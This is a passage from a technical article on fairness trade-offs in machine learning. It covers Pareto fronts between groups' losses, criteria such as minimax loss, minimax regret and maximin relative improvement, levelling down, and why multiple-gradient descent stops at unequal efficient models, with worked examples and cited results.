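2. From each model, make a few short training runs on random batches of data, moving in a common descent direction at each step, and add the models at which these runs end.
3. Delete every model that another one on the list dominates.

In their experiments, the list began with five random models. The algorithm stopped when the list had more than 1,500 models or any training chain passed 1,000 steps. They also thinned the list wherever models crowded together.

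Suppose the list contains only the model t = 1, y = 1 from the worked example, with losses of 2 for A and 3 for B. The algorithm adds an altered copy at t = 0.8, y = 1, with losses of 1.64 and 3.44. A training step of size 0.1 then lowers y to 0.8 in both models, giving losses of (1.64, 2.64) and (1.28, 3.08). These two models dominate the two they came from, so the algorithm deletes the older pair. It keeps both new models because each is better for one group. The training steps bring the list closer to the front, and the altered copies spread it out.

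Liu and Vicente compared PF-SMG with caps on 40 datasets, half synthetic and half drawn from the Adult Income data. They pooled the two methods' models and counted how many of each remained undominated. Caps did slightly better, but PF-SMG's models were more evenly spread and each took less computing time. PF-SMG also did better on hypervolume, which combines quality and spread. It is the area of the loss pairs that a set of models dominates, up to a fixed bad point. If the bad point is (2, 2), the outer two models in the three-model example have a hypervolume of 3, and adding the middle one raises it to 3.16.

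When new data arrive, the algorithm can start from the old list instead of from random models. The algorithm can also handle more than two objectives. Liu and Vicente ran it on the Adult Income data with three objectives, loss, a gender gap and a race gap, and found no conflict between the two gaps. No theorem guarantees that the list will eventually cover the whole front, as the known results concern convergence to a single point.

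Using covariance as a stand-in for the gap is also a weakness, because a model with zero covariance can still have a gap. Liu and Vicente applied PF-SMG to records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from the COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the most accurate model wrongly predicted reoffending for 35% of Black defendants and 17.5% of white ones. The model with zero covariance, at the fair end of the front as measured by covariance, still had rates of 28% and 23%.

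### Threshold sweeps

Searching through parameters may be unnecessary if the model's output is a yes-or-no decision based on a probability. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider a decision maker, such as a bank, that knows each person's probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Each decision has a value to the bank and a benefit or harm to the person. Unfairness can be any single number based on the groups' average benefits, for example the difference between them. They prove that every efficient rule applies a cut-off to the probability, and that this cut-off may differ between groups.

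Their proof shows how to improve any other rule by swapping decisions. Imagine 200 applicants from one group, of whom 100 have an 80% chance of repaying and 100 have a 40% chance. If the bank approves half of each, it makes 100 loans and can expect 60 repayments. If it approves only the applicants with an 80% chance, it still makes 100 loans but can expect 80 repayments. The bank does better without changing the group's selection rate, so the gap in selection rates between groups also stays the same.

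Earlier theorems of this kind mostly required full equality between groups and gave minimum cut-offs, where people above the cut-off get a yes. Wilms and Heitz also cover partial fairness, and show that an efficient rule can have a maximum cut-off, where only people below it get a yes. Their example fits a treatment that saves sick patients but harms healthy ones. If a patient has probability p of being sick, treatment has an expected benefit of 2p − 1 for the patient and a value of 1.5p − 0.5 for the decision maker. With no fairness objective, the decision maker treats everyone whose p is above one third. But in a simulated population, once the gap in average benefit between groups had to be below 0.18, the efficient rules treated the members of one group who were least likely to be sick and refused those most likely to be.

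This happens because that group was the better off of the two, and these rules reduce its benefit with the smallest loss to the decision maker. Treating someone who is certainly healthy lowers the group's total benefit by 1 and the decision maker's value by 0.5. Once everyone in the group is being treated, the next step with the smallest loss per unit of benefit removed is to refuse someone who is certainly sick, which lowers both by 1. Refusing someone with a 60% chance of being sick lowers the group's benefit by only 0.2 and the decision maker's value by 0.4, which is twice the loss per unit. This is levelling down, here by withholding treatment from the patients who need it most, and it is efficient because the only objectives are the decision maker's value and the gap.

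Wilms and Heitz trace the front by trying every combination of cut-offs on a grid and discarding the dominated ones. Each group has M possible cut-offs, and each can serve as a minimum or a maximum, so two groups give 2M × 2M rules. They used 1,000 cut-offs per group, which gives four million rules. Each rule is quick to evaluate because its results depend only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group. A designer who knows those distributions can find the front without good predictions of individual outcomes, but needs good predictions to apply a rule.

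Wilms and Heitz also compared a sweep with PF-SMG on the Adult Income data. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people, without gender as an input, and tried 100 × 100 pairs of minimum cut-offs on another 40,222. The resulting front clearly dominated PF-SMG's. The sweep had the advantage of setting separate cut-offs for men and women, but this does not explain the whole difference, because PF-SMG was also less accurate at the most accurate end of the front, where the best cut-off is 0.5 for both groups. Wilms and Heitz chose the best pairs on the same people they used to report the results, which also favours the sweep, but the effect is probably small with only two numbers to choose and so many people.

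PF-SMG had no access to gender either, but when the gap in selection rates was 0.05, its decisions came close to using a different cut-off for each group, evidently because the other features gave enough information about gender. Wilms and Heitz ask whether such a model should count as discriminatory if explicit group cut-offs do. Where the law forbids group cut-offs, their front is still useful as a limit that no rule based on the same information can beat. But it covers only one measure of unfairness at a time, so it leaves out equalised odds, which needs two.

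Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, compute the best trade-offs available from a particular trained model. They describe the model's decisions with a confusion vector, which records how often it makes each kind of correct and incorrect decision. Finding the highest accuracy for a given level of fairness then becomes a convex problem, so dents in the front are not an obstacle. To reach these trade-offs, they retrain the network's last layer with a separate constant for each group. Adding a constant to a group's scores has the same effect as moving its cut-off.

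### One model for many trade-offs

Weighted sums and caps need a new training run for every point. A network that takes the desired trade-off as an input can cover the whole front in one run. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) uses such a network to estimate the full trade-off curve between accuracy and unfairness. During training, the strength of the fairness penalty varies and the network receives it along with the data, so it learns to respond to each value. The designer can then change the strength without retraining.

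Some methods build the trade-off into a network. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces another network's parameters, to trace the front between overall accuracy and equal accuracy across groups. In one dataset of tweets, a classifier trained only for overall accuracy correctly classified 90.4% of tweets by white authors and 84.5% of those by African American authors. *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trains a single model with two sets of parameters and mixes them at prediction time. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the distributions of the model's predictions for men and women became more similar as the mix shifted from one set to the other.

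*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) proposes a method called MOSEL. It splits a network into early layers, which are the same for every trade-off, and later layers, which also receive a list of weights on the objectives. For each batch of data, the training procedure draws these weights at random, uses them to combine the losses (by a weighted sum or a smooth version of Chebyshev weighting), and updates both parts of the network, with the later layers learning more slowly. In a test on an image network with about 17.5 million parameters, MOSEL added 672 parameters and took about as long to train as an ordinary model.

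Celik and colleagues measured the trade-off between classification error and the gap in true positive rates on four datasets. They compared MOSEL with COSMOS, an earlier network that also takes weights as input, and with an ordinary classifier with group-specific cut-offs. The table gives the hypervolume on test data as a share of the maximum possible, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Group cut-offs |
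|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Default (credit) | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace (photographs) | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

MOSEL was far better than COSMOS on the photographs but only slightly better, if at all, on the other three datasets. Group cut-offs did best on COMPAS and about as well as MOSEL on two other datasets. They did badly on the Adult Income data, but Celik and colleagues tried only pairs of cut-offs that aimed at the same true positive rate in both groups. This left out the more accurate but less fair pairs that a full sweep would have included.

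The weighted-sum version of MOSEL did better than the Chebyshev version on two of the datasets and about equally well on COMPAS. If dents in the front were a serious problem in these datasets, the Chebyshev version would probably have done better. The advantage of Chebyshev weighting therefore seems small on these datasets, though this does not refute Wei and Niethammer's argument, since the two versions may also differ in how well they train.

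Celik and colleagues also prove that a solution to MOSEL's training problem is Pareto stationary for the weights it receives. The proof assumes that the shared early layers are optimal for every set of weights at once. But training on randomly drawn weights would normally make those layers good on average rather than optimal for each set, so the theorem may not apply to a network trained this way. When losses are not convex, a Pareto stationary model also may not be efficient.

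### Adjusting the trade-off after training

Regulators or managers may change their minds about the right trade-off once a model is in use. With group cut-offs, a designer can respond without retraining. Sakata and Fukuchi build on a method called FairBayes, which estimates each person's probability of a yes and then finds the most accurate decisions for a given limit on the gap in selection rates. If group A has the higher selection rate, the cut-offs are

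- group A: 1/2 + s ÷ (2 × A's share of the population)
- group B: 1/2 − s ÷ (2 × B's share of the population)

where s starts at 0 and rises until the gap is within the limit. The gap shrinks steadily as s rises, so the computer can find the right value quickly by repeatedly halving the range. With population shares of 80% and 20%, an s of 0.08 gives cut-offs of 0.55 for A and 0.3 for B. The smaller group's cut-off moves four times as far because changing its selection rate affects fewer people.

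How much accuracy is lost this way depends on where people's probabilities lie. With a cut-off of 0.3, someone in group B with a probability of 0.35 gets a yes, which is correct 35% of the time. If the designer relaxes the limit and the cut-off rises to 0.4, that person gets a no, which is correct 65% of the time. The gain in accuracy is largest for people near the strictest cut-off, because their decisions are the most likely to be wrong. Their decisions are also the first to change. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the network to move probabilities towards the cut-offs that close the gap completely, while keeping its predictions accurate. For a given accuracy at zero gap, accuracy then recovers faster as the limit loosens.

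Sakata and Fukuchi tested their method on two image datasets and two tabular ones. Its hypervolume was higher than that of plain FairBayes on all four, though the difference was small on the Adult Income data (0.801 against 0.785, with standard deviations of about 0.04). It also beat a network of the type used in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a network may have to be about twice as wide to match models trained separately for each trade-off, so every prediction would take more computation. Compared with methods that do train separate models, their method had the highest hypervolume on two datasets, but FairBiNN beat it on the other two.

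The method works only for two groups and yes-or-no labels, and it does not cover equalised odds. It also requires knowing each person's group, both to choose the cut-off and because it fits a separate scoring model for each group. This raises the same legal obstacles as giving each group its own model, and it leaves each scoring model with only one group's data for training.

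## Which point on the front counts as fair

The efficient models in the worked example range from t = 0, where group A has a loss of 0 and group B a loss of 5, to t = 2, where the losses are 4 and 1. Efficiency rules out any model that could be improved for one group without hurting the other, but it does not rank the models that remain. To choose among them, a designer needs another rule for weighing one group's loss against the other's.

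Ordinary training already applies such a rule, which economists call utilitarian. It gives t = 0.4. Liang and colleagues point out that it automatically gives a minority less weight. Weighting the two groups equally gives t = 1, with losses of 1 and 2. Under the other criteria, a designer first chooses the desired pattern of losses and then derives the weights from it.

### Equal loss and minimax loss

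The simplest pattern is equality:

loss of A = loss of B

Supporters of the equal-loss criterion regard any difference between the groups' losses as unfair in itself. In the example, the criterion selects t = 1.25, where both losses are 1.5625.

The minimax criterion looks only at whichever group does worst, and asks for the model that minimises

max(loss of A, loss of B)

Economists call this criterion Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by how well their worst-off members do. The criterion also gives t = 1.25, because below that value B has the higher loss and raising t reduces B's loss, while above it A has the higher loss and lowering t reduces A's loss.

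Martinez and colleagues prove that if an efficient model has the same loss for every group, no other model has a smaller worst-group loss, so the two criteria agree. Suppose an efficient model gives every group a loss of 1.5625. A model with a smaller worst-group loss would have a loss below 1.5625 for every group. It would then dominate the first model, which is impossible because the first model is efficient.

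They also note that with two groups, the efficient model with the smallest gap is always the minimax one. With three groups this can fail. Suppose only two models are available, with group losses of (1, 3.5, 4) and (3, 3, 5). Neither dominates the other, because the second is better for the middle group and the first is better for the other two. The second has the smaller gap between its best and worst losses (2 instead of 3), but the first has the smaller worst loss (4 instead of 5).

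Minimax can also leave models tied. Suppose the lender with clear and unclear applicants uses a model that takes each applicant's group as an input. B's loss cannot go below 0.218, so A's loss can be anything from 0.122 to 0.218 without changing the worst loss. Martinez and colleagues therefore apply minimax only to efficient models, which sets A's loss at 0.122. Another remedy, called leximin, minimises the worst loss first, then the second worst among the models that tie, and so on.

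### Minimax on hospital records

In 2020, Martinez and colleagues tested minimax on MIMIC-III, a collection of records from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained a neural network to predict from the words in clinical notes whether a patient would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity (white or not) and whether they died. The groups ranged from 0.4% to 57% of the patients. The table compares ordinary training, training that samples every group equally often, and minimax training. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

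| Training | All patients | Mean of the eight groups | Worst group | Largest difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Balanced groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |

Minimax raised the worst group's accuracy by 53.6 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 13.3. Most of the worst group's gain came from balancing the groups. Compared with balancing alone, minimax raised the worst group's accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered the average by 3.2.

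The result also has less to do with age or ethnicity than it might seem, because the groups are defined partly by outcome. Most patients survive, so a network that rarely predicts death is right about most patients but wrong about most of those who die. Martinez and colleagues included the outcome for this reason. To identify more of the deaths, the network has to raise more false alarms among survivors. Whether that justifies losing 13 points of average accuracy depends on how much worse it is to miss a death than to raise a false alarm, and accuracy weights the two errors equally.

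Minimax made much less difference on the Adult Income data, with women and men as the groups. In a logistic regression, it raised men's accuracy from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered women's from 92.3% to 91.9%, changes about as large as the variation between runs. Minimax protects the group with the highest loss, which is not always the group that discrimination has harmed. Here it protected men, probably because fewer women in these records have high incomes, which makes women's income bracket easier to guess.

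### Shortfall from each group's own best

When one group is much harder to predict, the other group's loss can have no influence on which model minimax selects. In the earlier variant of the worked example, the fixed part of B's loss is 5 instead of 1. B then has the higher loss at every efficient point, so minimax selects B's own best model, t = 2, where the losses are 4 for A and 5 for B. Compared with t = 1, A's loss is 3 higher and B's is only 1 lower.

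Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, object to minimax loss on these grounds. If one group has a large error that no model can remove, training for the worst group can turn into training for that group alone. They subtract the unavoidable part first:

regret of a group = its loss − the lowest loss that any model in the class gives it

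The minimax regret criterion then minimizes the largest regret. In the worked example, the regrets are t² for A and (2 − t)² for B, whatever the fixed part of B's loss. They are equal at t = 1, so minimax regret gives losses of 1 for A and 2 for B in the original example, and 1 and 6 in the noisier one.

Equal weights give the same point, but only because the two regret curves have the same shape. If A's loss were 4t² instead of t², equal weights would give t = 0.4 and minimax regret would give t = 2/3.

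Minimax loss and minimax regret would select the same point on the front for MIMIC-III. Each group contains only patients who died or only patients who survived, so a model that always predicts that outcome is perfect for the group. Every group's lowest possible loss is therefore zero, which makes its regret equal to its loss.

In most other problems, the choice between minimax loss and minimax regret depends on where the noise comes from. If B's outcomes are simply more variable, it seems unreasonable to keep raising A's loss for small gains to B. But if a hospital has kept worse records on B, minimax regret takes the bad records as given and does not compensate B for them. Minimax loss does compensate B, by raising A's loss, although A's patients did not keep the records either. To use minimax regret, the designer also has to know the lowest loss achievable for each group, which is hard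 to estimate for a small group.

### Shares of the possible improvement

Regret treats one unit of extra loss as equally serious for every group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that this goes wrong when a model can do much more for one group than for another. They start from a baseline, such as predicting the average outcome for everybody, and measure how far each group gets from there towards its own best model:

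relative improvement = (baseline loss − loss) ÷ (baseline loss − group's lowest loss)

A group scores 0 if it does no better than under the baseline and 1 if it gets the model that is best for it. The criterion maximizes the lowest group score.

The paper's main example uses 2018 survey records of full-time workers in North Dakota. The task was to predict income from age alone, with white and non-white workers as the groups. Age could improve predictions for non-white workers about ten times as much as for white workers. Minimax regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, their regrets are about 1.74 and 1.8 units. The criterion is meant to make regrets nearly equal, but white workers could gain only 1 unit, so a regret of 1.74 leaves them worse off than the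 baseline. Maximin relative improvement gave both groups a 57% improvement.

Differences of this kind are common. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 50 states, grouping people by sex or by race and using each of four features, for a total of 400 cases. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and one was more than twice the other in 26%.

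The criterion comes from bargaining theory, where Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed it in 1975. The groups are the bargainers, and the baseline is what they get if they fail to agree. With two groups, it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The result is efficient.
- Swapping the groups' names swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- Measuring one group's loss in different units, or adding a constant to it, does not change the chosen model.
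- If new models become available, and the baseline and the other group's best loss stay the same, a group does not end up worse off.

No rule meets all four conditions when there are more than two groups, so Han and colleagues use a leximin version and weaken the last condition. They also prove that no group does worse than under the baseline if the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline scores 0 for every group, so the highest minimum score among the available models cannot be negative.

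In the worked example, suppose an older model has losses of 0.5 for A and 5.5 for B, so the possible improvements are 0.5 and 4.5. Relative improvement gives t = 0.5, where the losses are 0.25 and 3.25 and each group gets half of its possible improvement. Minimax regret would double A's loss from 0.5 to 1. If the older model instead had losses of 2 and 3, both possible improvements would be 2, and relative improvement would give t = 1, the same point as minimax regret.

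The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Han and colleagues accept this and recommend a simple default that is fixed in advance and is not already a compromise between the groups. Such a default can be hard to find. In the worked example, ordinary training predicts the average outcome, 0.4, for everyone. This model is efficient, so no change can help both groups, and if it is used as the baseline, the criterion returns it unchanged. An existing model is also a questionable baseline if it has served one group badly, because the criterion then protects the other group's advantage.

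The third condition is also open to doubt. It makes sense when two groups' losses are not comparable. But if a wrong diagnosis is equally bad for patients in either group, the losses are already in the same unit, and a rule that ignores the unit discards information. Han and colleagues suggest that designers first decide which conditions matter in their setting, and these conditions then determine the rule. They do not claim that their own criterion is always best.

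The table shows the point selected by each criterion and by two other bargaining rules. One of these rules gives both groups the same reduction in loss from the baseline and makes it as large as possible. The other, due to John Nash, maximises the product of the two reductions. All three bargaining rules use the older model, with losses of 0.5 and 5.5, as the baseline. In the last column, the older model's loss for B also rises by 4.

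| Criterion | t | A's loss | B's loss | t if B's fixed loss is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.56 | 0.4 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal loss | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 2.25 |
| Minimax loss | 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 2 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximin relative improvement | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| Equal reduction from baseline | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
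| Nash bargaining | 0.35 | 0.12 | 3.72 | 0.35 |

Only equal loss and minimax loss respond to the extra noise, and only equal loss leaves the efficient range.

### Levelling down

When B's fixed loss is 5, moving from the minimax point to the equal-loss point at t = 2.25 is levelling down, because it raises A's loss from 4 to 5.0625 and B's from 5 to 5.0625.

A second lemma from Martinez and colleagues shows that any equal-loss model gives every group a loss at least as high as the worst-off group's loss under minimax. This is because the loss that all groups share is also the model's worst loss, and no model has a worst loss below the minimax value.

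A designer who must have equality can therefore start from the minimax model and add errors for the better-off group until the losses match. In the example, a model with access to group membership could predict 1 or 3 with equal probability for A instead of 2. The squared errors are 1 and 9, so A's loss becomes 5, the same as B's. Both groups are better off than at t = 2.25, but the only change from the minimax model is that A's predictions are worse.

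Martinez and colleagues tried a correction of this kind on MIMIC-III, using a method from Hardt and colleagues to equalise accuracy across the eight groups. It narrowed the largest difference between groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and the worst group had 72.0% instead of 72.6%. The better-served groups lost accuracy, and the worst-served one got none of it. (The correction also needs each patient's group, which here includes whether the patient died, so no hospital could use it for prediction.)

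The average-gap front contains such points because some designers would put enough weight on the gap to choose them. Suppose a designer minimises the average loss plus λ times the gap. Raising the better-off group's loss by 1 raises the average by that group's population share and reduces the gap by 1. Levelling down therefore lowers the total whenever λ exceeds that share. The share is 0.8 in the example, but if it were 0.2, any λ above 0.2 would be enough.

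Whether real fairness constraints level down depends partly on whether the model can use group membership. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) studies the best possible yes-or-no classifiers under common fairness constraints. If the model can use group membership, the constraints never make the disadvantaged group worse off or the advantaged group better off. If it cannot, they can make both groups better off or both worse off. Suppose a lender approves only one type of applicant, which makes up 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A model that uses only the applicant's type can equalise approval rates by approving everyone or by approving no one, and which option costs the lender less depends on the data.

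Levelling down has also occurred in a deployed system. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce differences in how it delivers ads to different groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines the resulting system with real ads and reports that the system reduced the differences the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement could have ruled out this way of complying by also requiring that the total number of times the ads appear not fall.

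### Whether equality can justify it

Philosophers debated this long before fairness metrics existed. The levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made well known in the 1990s, holds that a change that is worse for some people and better for nobody cannot be an improvement in any respect. An egalitarian can reply that equality is one of several values, and that levelling down is usually wrong on balance. Brown (2003) explains in *Giving Up Levelling Down* that this reply does not fully answer the objection, because anyone who thinks equality is good in itself must still find something good in levelling down, even if other considerations always outweigh it.

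In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, Gustafsson (2020) directs the levelling-down objection at egalitarians who also value people's welfare. He argues that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves the badness of inequality with as little weight as possible in the overall judgement. The penalty λ has a similar limit. A designer who cares about both the average and the gap can always avoid levelling down only by keeping λ at or below the better-off group's share.

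A designer can give extra weight to whoever is worse off instead of minimizing the gap, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. One way is to square each group's loss before averaging, so that large losses count for more. In the original example, this gives t ≈ 0.87, with losses of about 0.75 and 2.29. A designer using such a rule would never choose a dominated model, because a higher loss for any group always makes the total worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends that designers consider prioritarian and maximin rules alongside equality, as well as sufficientarian rules, which aim to bring everyone up to some adequate level.

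It also describes a compromise that seeks equality but sets a minimum standard for each group. The result depends on those standards. With B's fixed loss at 5, a limit of 4 on A's loss stops the designer at t = 2, before any levelling down. A limit of 0.16, A's loss under ordinary training, would prevent levelling down but also block every move that helps B.

Liang and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects chose more equal divisions that left everyone with less. This is evidence that some people prefer equality even when it makes everyone worse off, but it doesn't show that the preference is right.

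A better defence of some of these choices is that the group losses may leave out what people care about. In the earlier example of the perfect loan classifier, equalising approval rates raises B's loss and leaves A's unchanged, so neither group gains accuracy. But some people in group B get loans they would not otherwise have had. Whether they are better off depends on how a default would affect them, which the error rate does not measure.

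Liu and colleagues explain that under American employment law, a hiring procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful, even if the employer has a business reason for it, when an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. They also show how often accuracy and fairness conflict when they are measured differently. If the set of achievable results has no sharp corners, some designer who values fairness could prefer a model that is less accurate for both groups, unless every model on the group-loss front already has a fairness gap of zero.

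## Why descent stops at the first efficient point it reaches

A designer who has chosen a point on the front still has to train a model that reaches it. One approach is to follow common descent directions, which lower every group's loss at once, until no such direction remains. Training then stops at the first efficient model it reaches, however unequal the groups' losses are there.

### Pareto stationary points

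Gradient descent on a single loss stops where the gradient is zero. With several losses, it stops where some weighted average of their gradients is zero, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. A model at such a point is called Pareto stationary.

In the worked example, A's gradient (2t, 2y) and B's gradient (2t − 4, 2y) have a weighted average of (2t − 4w, 2y), where w is the weight on B. That average is zero only if y = 0 and w = t/2. Since w must lie between 0 and 1, the stationary models are those with y = 0 and t from 0 to 2, which is the Pareto set.

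The two sets do not always match. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the standard result for smooth objectives. Every efficient model is Pareto stationary. The converse holds if the objectives are strictly convex, meaning convex with no straight or flat stretches. If the objectives are convex but not strictly so, a stationary model may be only weakly efficient. No other model is better on every objective, but one may be better on some and equal on the rest. (Without convexity, a stationary model can be far from the front.)

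### The multiple-gradient method

The best-known way to follow common descent directions is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, which Désidéri (2012) published. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each objective.
2. Find the weights that make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible.
3. If that average is zero, stop. Otherwise, take a small step against it.

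Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA to deep networks. For two objectives they give a formula for the weights. If g_A and g_B are the gradients, then

weight on A = (g_B − g_A)·g_B ÷ |g_B − g_A|²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |…|² is a squared length. If the formula gives a value below 0, it becomes 0, and a value above 1 becomes 1. In the worked example, g_B − g_A is always (−4, 0), so the formula gives A a weight of 1 − t/2, which leaves t/2 for B. When t is between 0 and 2, the shortest average is therefore (0, 2y), so the step changes only y.

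A short proof, which appears in *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026), shows that an MGDA step raises no objective to first order. Let d be the shortest average and g the gradient of any one objective. Moving a fraction s of the way from d to g gives another weighted average, whose squared length is

|d|² + 2s(d·g − |d|²) + s²|g − d|²

If d·g were less than |d|², the middle term would be negative, and for a small enough s it would outweigh the last term. The new average would then be shorter than d, which is impossible. Therefore d·g is at least |d|² for every objective. A step of size η against d changes an objective by about −η(d·g), so every objective falls by at least about η|d|² unless d is zero.

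When d is zero, no common descent direction exists. Such a direction would have a negative dot product with every gradient, and so with every weighted average of them, but one of those averages is zero, so its dot product with any direction is also zero.

The proof also shows how MGDA divides the improvement among the objectives. The weighted average of the numbers d·g is |d|², and none of them is below |d|², so d·g equals |d|² for every objective with a positive weight. Those objectives all fall at the same rate. If both group losses have positive weights, the gap between them stays the same, apart from errors that shrink with the step size.

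*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives an equivalent description of the step. MGDA takes the direction that makes the slowest-improving objective improve as fast as possible, with a penalty on step length. This resembles the minimax criterion, but minimax compares the losses themselves, whereas MGDA compares improvements from the current model and so takes no account of which group is already better off.

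### An efficient model with a large gap

Suppose training starts at t = 0.3, y = 1, where the loss is 1.09 for A and 4.89 for B. The gradients are (0.6, 2) for A and (−3.4, 2) for B. Their shortest weighted average is (0, 2), with weights 0.85 and 0.15. A step of size 0.1 lowers y to 0.8 and leaves t at 0.3. Every later step multiplies y by 0.8 again, so after 20 steps y is about 0.01.

The path leads straight to (0.3, 0), where the losses are 0.09 and 3.89. Both have fallen by 1, so the gap has stayed at 3.8. The gradients are now 0.6 and −3.4 in the t direction and zero in the y direction, and they cancel with the same weights of 0.85 and 0.15. Raising t to 0.4 would help B far more than it would hurt A, but MGDA cannot make A worse off to help B, so training stops at a model that is efficient but unfair.

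MGDA gives B a weight of 0.15, which is lower than its population share of 0.2, so it ends at a worse model for B than ordinary training would. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the two groups' gradients, which puts most of the weight on the shorter gradient. A's gradient is shorter because A is already close to its own best model. A designer who expects MGDA to protect the group that is doing badly may therefore leave that group worse off than ordinary training would.

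Descent on the average loss, by contrast, has gradient (2t − 0.8, 2y), so with small steps it ends at t = 0.4, y = 0 from any start. There, A's gradient is 0.8 and B's is −3.2, which is four times as long. B's weight is a quarter of A's, so the weighted gradients cancel. At t = 0.3 they do not cancel under the same fixed weights, and descent continues.

*Optimization on Pareto sets* (Roy, So and Ma, 2023) shows that for strongly convex objectives (a stricter form of convexity, which both group losses satisfy), each list of weights has exactly one efficient model that minimises the weighted sum. A designer who fixes the weights therefore determines which model minimises the sum. MGDA instead recalculates the weights at every step, so its final weights describe where the run stopped and don't reflect the designer's preferences.

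### How the start decides the end

Any method that never raises a group's loss has this dependence on the start, not just MGDA. Such a method cannot move from an efficient model to one with different losses, because that would raise at least one group's loss. It would therefore stay at whichever of t = 0.3 and t = 1.7 it started from.

*Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) describes gradient-based solvers as moving from an arbitrary start through a series of models, each of which dominates the one before. The final model must therefore dominate the start as well. From (0.3, 1), this limits the endpoints on the front to those with t² at most 1.09 and (2 − t)² + 1 at most 4.89, so t must be between about 0.03 and 1.04. No choice of common descent directions can reach the equal-loss point at t = 1.25, because A's loss there is 1.5625,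 higher than its starting loss of 1.09.

A worse start leaves more room to improve both losses. At (0.3, 2), the losses are 4.09 and 7.89, and every efficient model dominates the start. A newly initialised network may be in a similar position, since it usually has high losses for everyone. But MGDA still goes straight from (0.3, 2) to (0.3, 0), so the extra room alone is not enough for it to reach the other efficient models.

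Starts with t above 2 or below 0 lead to the ends of the front. At (3, 1), the formula gives A a weight of −0.5, which MGDA raises to 0, so it follows B's gradient to B's best model at t = 2. By the same reasoning, every start with t below 0 leads to A's best model.

Running MGDA from many random starts may not trace the whole front. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, ran it ten times on a synthetic problem with two objectives, and the results covered only the middle of the front. The equal rates of improvement may explain this. If random starts have similar losses on the two objectives, the losses stay similar all the way to the front.

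The starting point matters even more when the Pareto set is in separate pieces. *GaussianPSL* (2025) describes two pieces with a region of dominated models between them. A run that starts near one piece ends on that piece, because every path to the other passes through models that are worse on at least one objective.

### A fair model with needlessly high losses

A designer might try to prevent the unfair result by making the squared gap, (5 − 4t)², an objective alongside the average loss. Squaring removes the sign of the gap, and the square, unlike the absolute value, has a gradient even where the gap is zero.

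MGDA can also stop at a model that is fair but inefficient. At t = 1.25, y = 1, both groups have a loss of 2.5625. The average loss has a gradient of (1.7, 2), but the squared gap is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on the squared gap makes the weighted average of the two gradients zero, so the model is Pareto stationary. MGDA stops there, even though lowering y to 0 would reduce both groups' losses to 1.5625 and keep them equal.

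This point is also only weakly efficient. No model improves on both objectives, because a squared gap of zero cannot get smaller. But the equal-loss point has the same gap and a lower average loss. The squared gap is convex but not strictly convex, because it does not change with y, so the stronger guarantee does not apply. Ta (2024) shows that standard MGDA can converge to weakly efficient points and argues that researchers often overlook this problem. Ta studied it in systems of several learning agents, where each agent's reward is an objective.

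The run can also stall at equal losses if it starts near them. At (1.3, 1), the gradients are (1.8, 2) for the average loss and (1.6, 0) for the squared gap. Their shortest weighted average is the second gradient alone, so MGDA changes only t and, with small steps, approaches (1.25, 1). The same happens from any start with t between 1.25 and about 1.307, whatever the value of y. On the way from (1.3, 1), B's loss rises from 2.49 to 2.5625 because it is no longer a separate objective.

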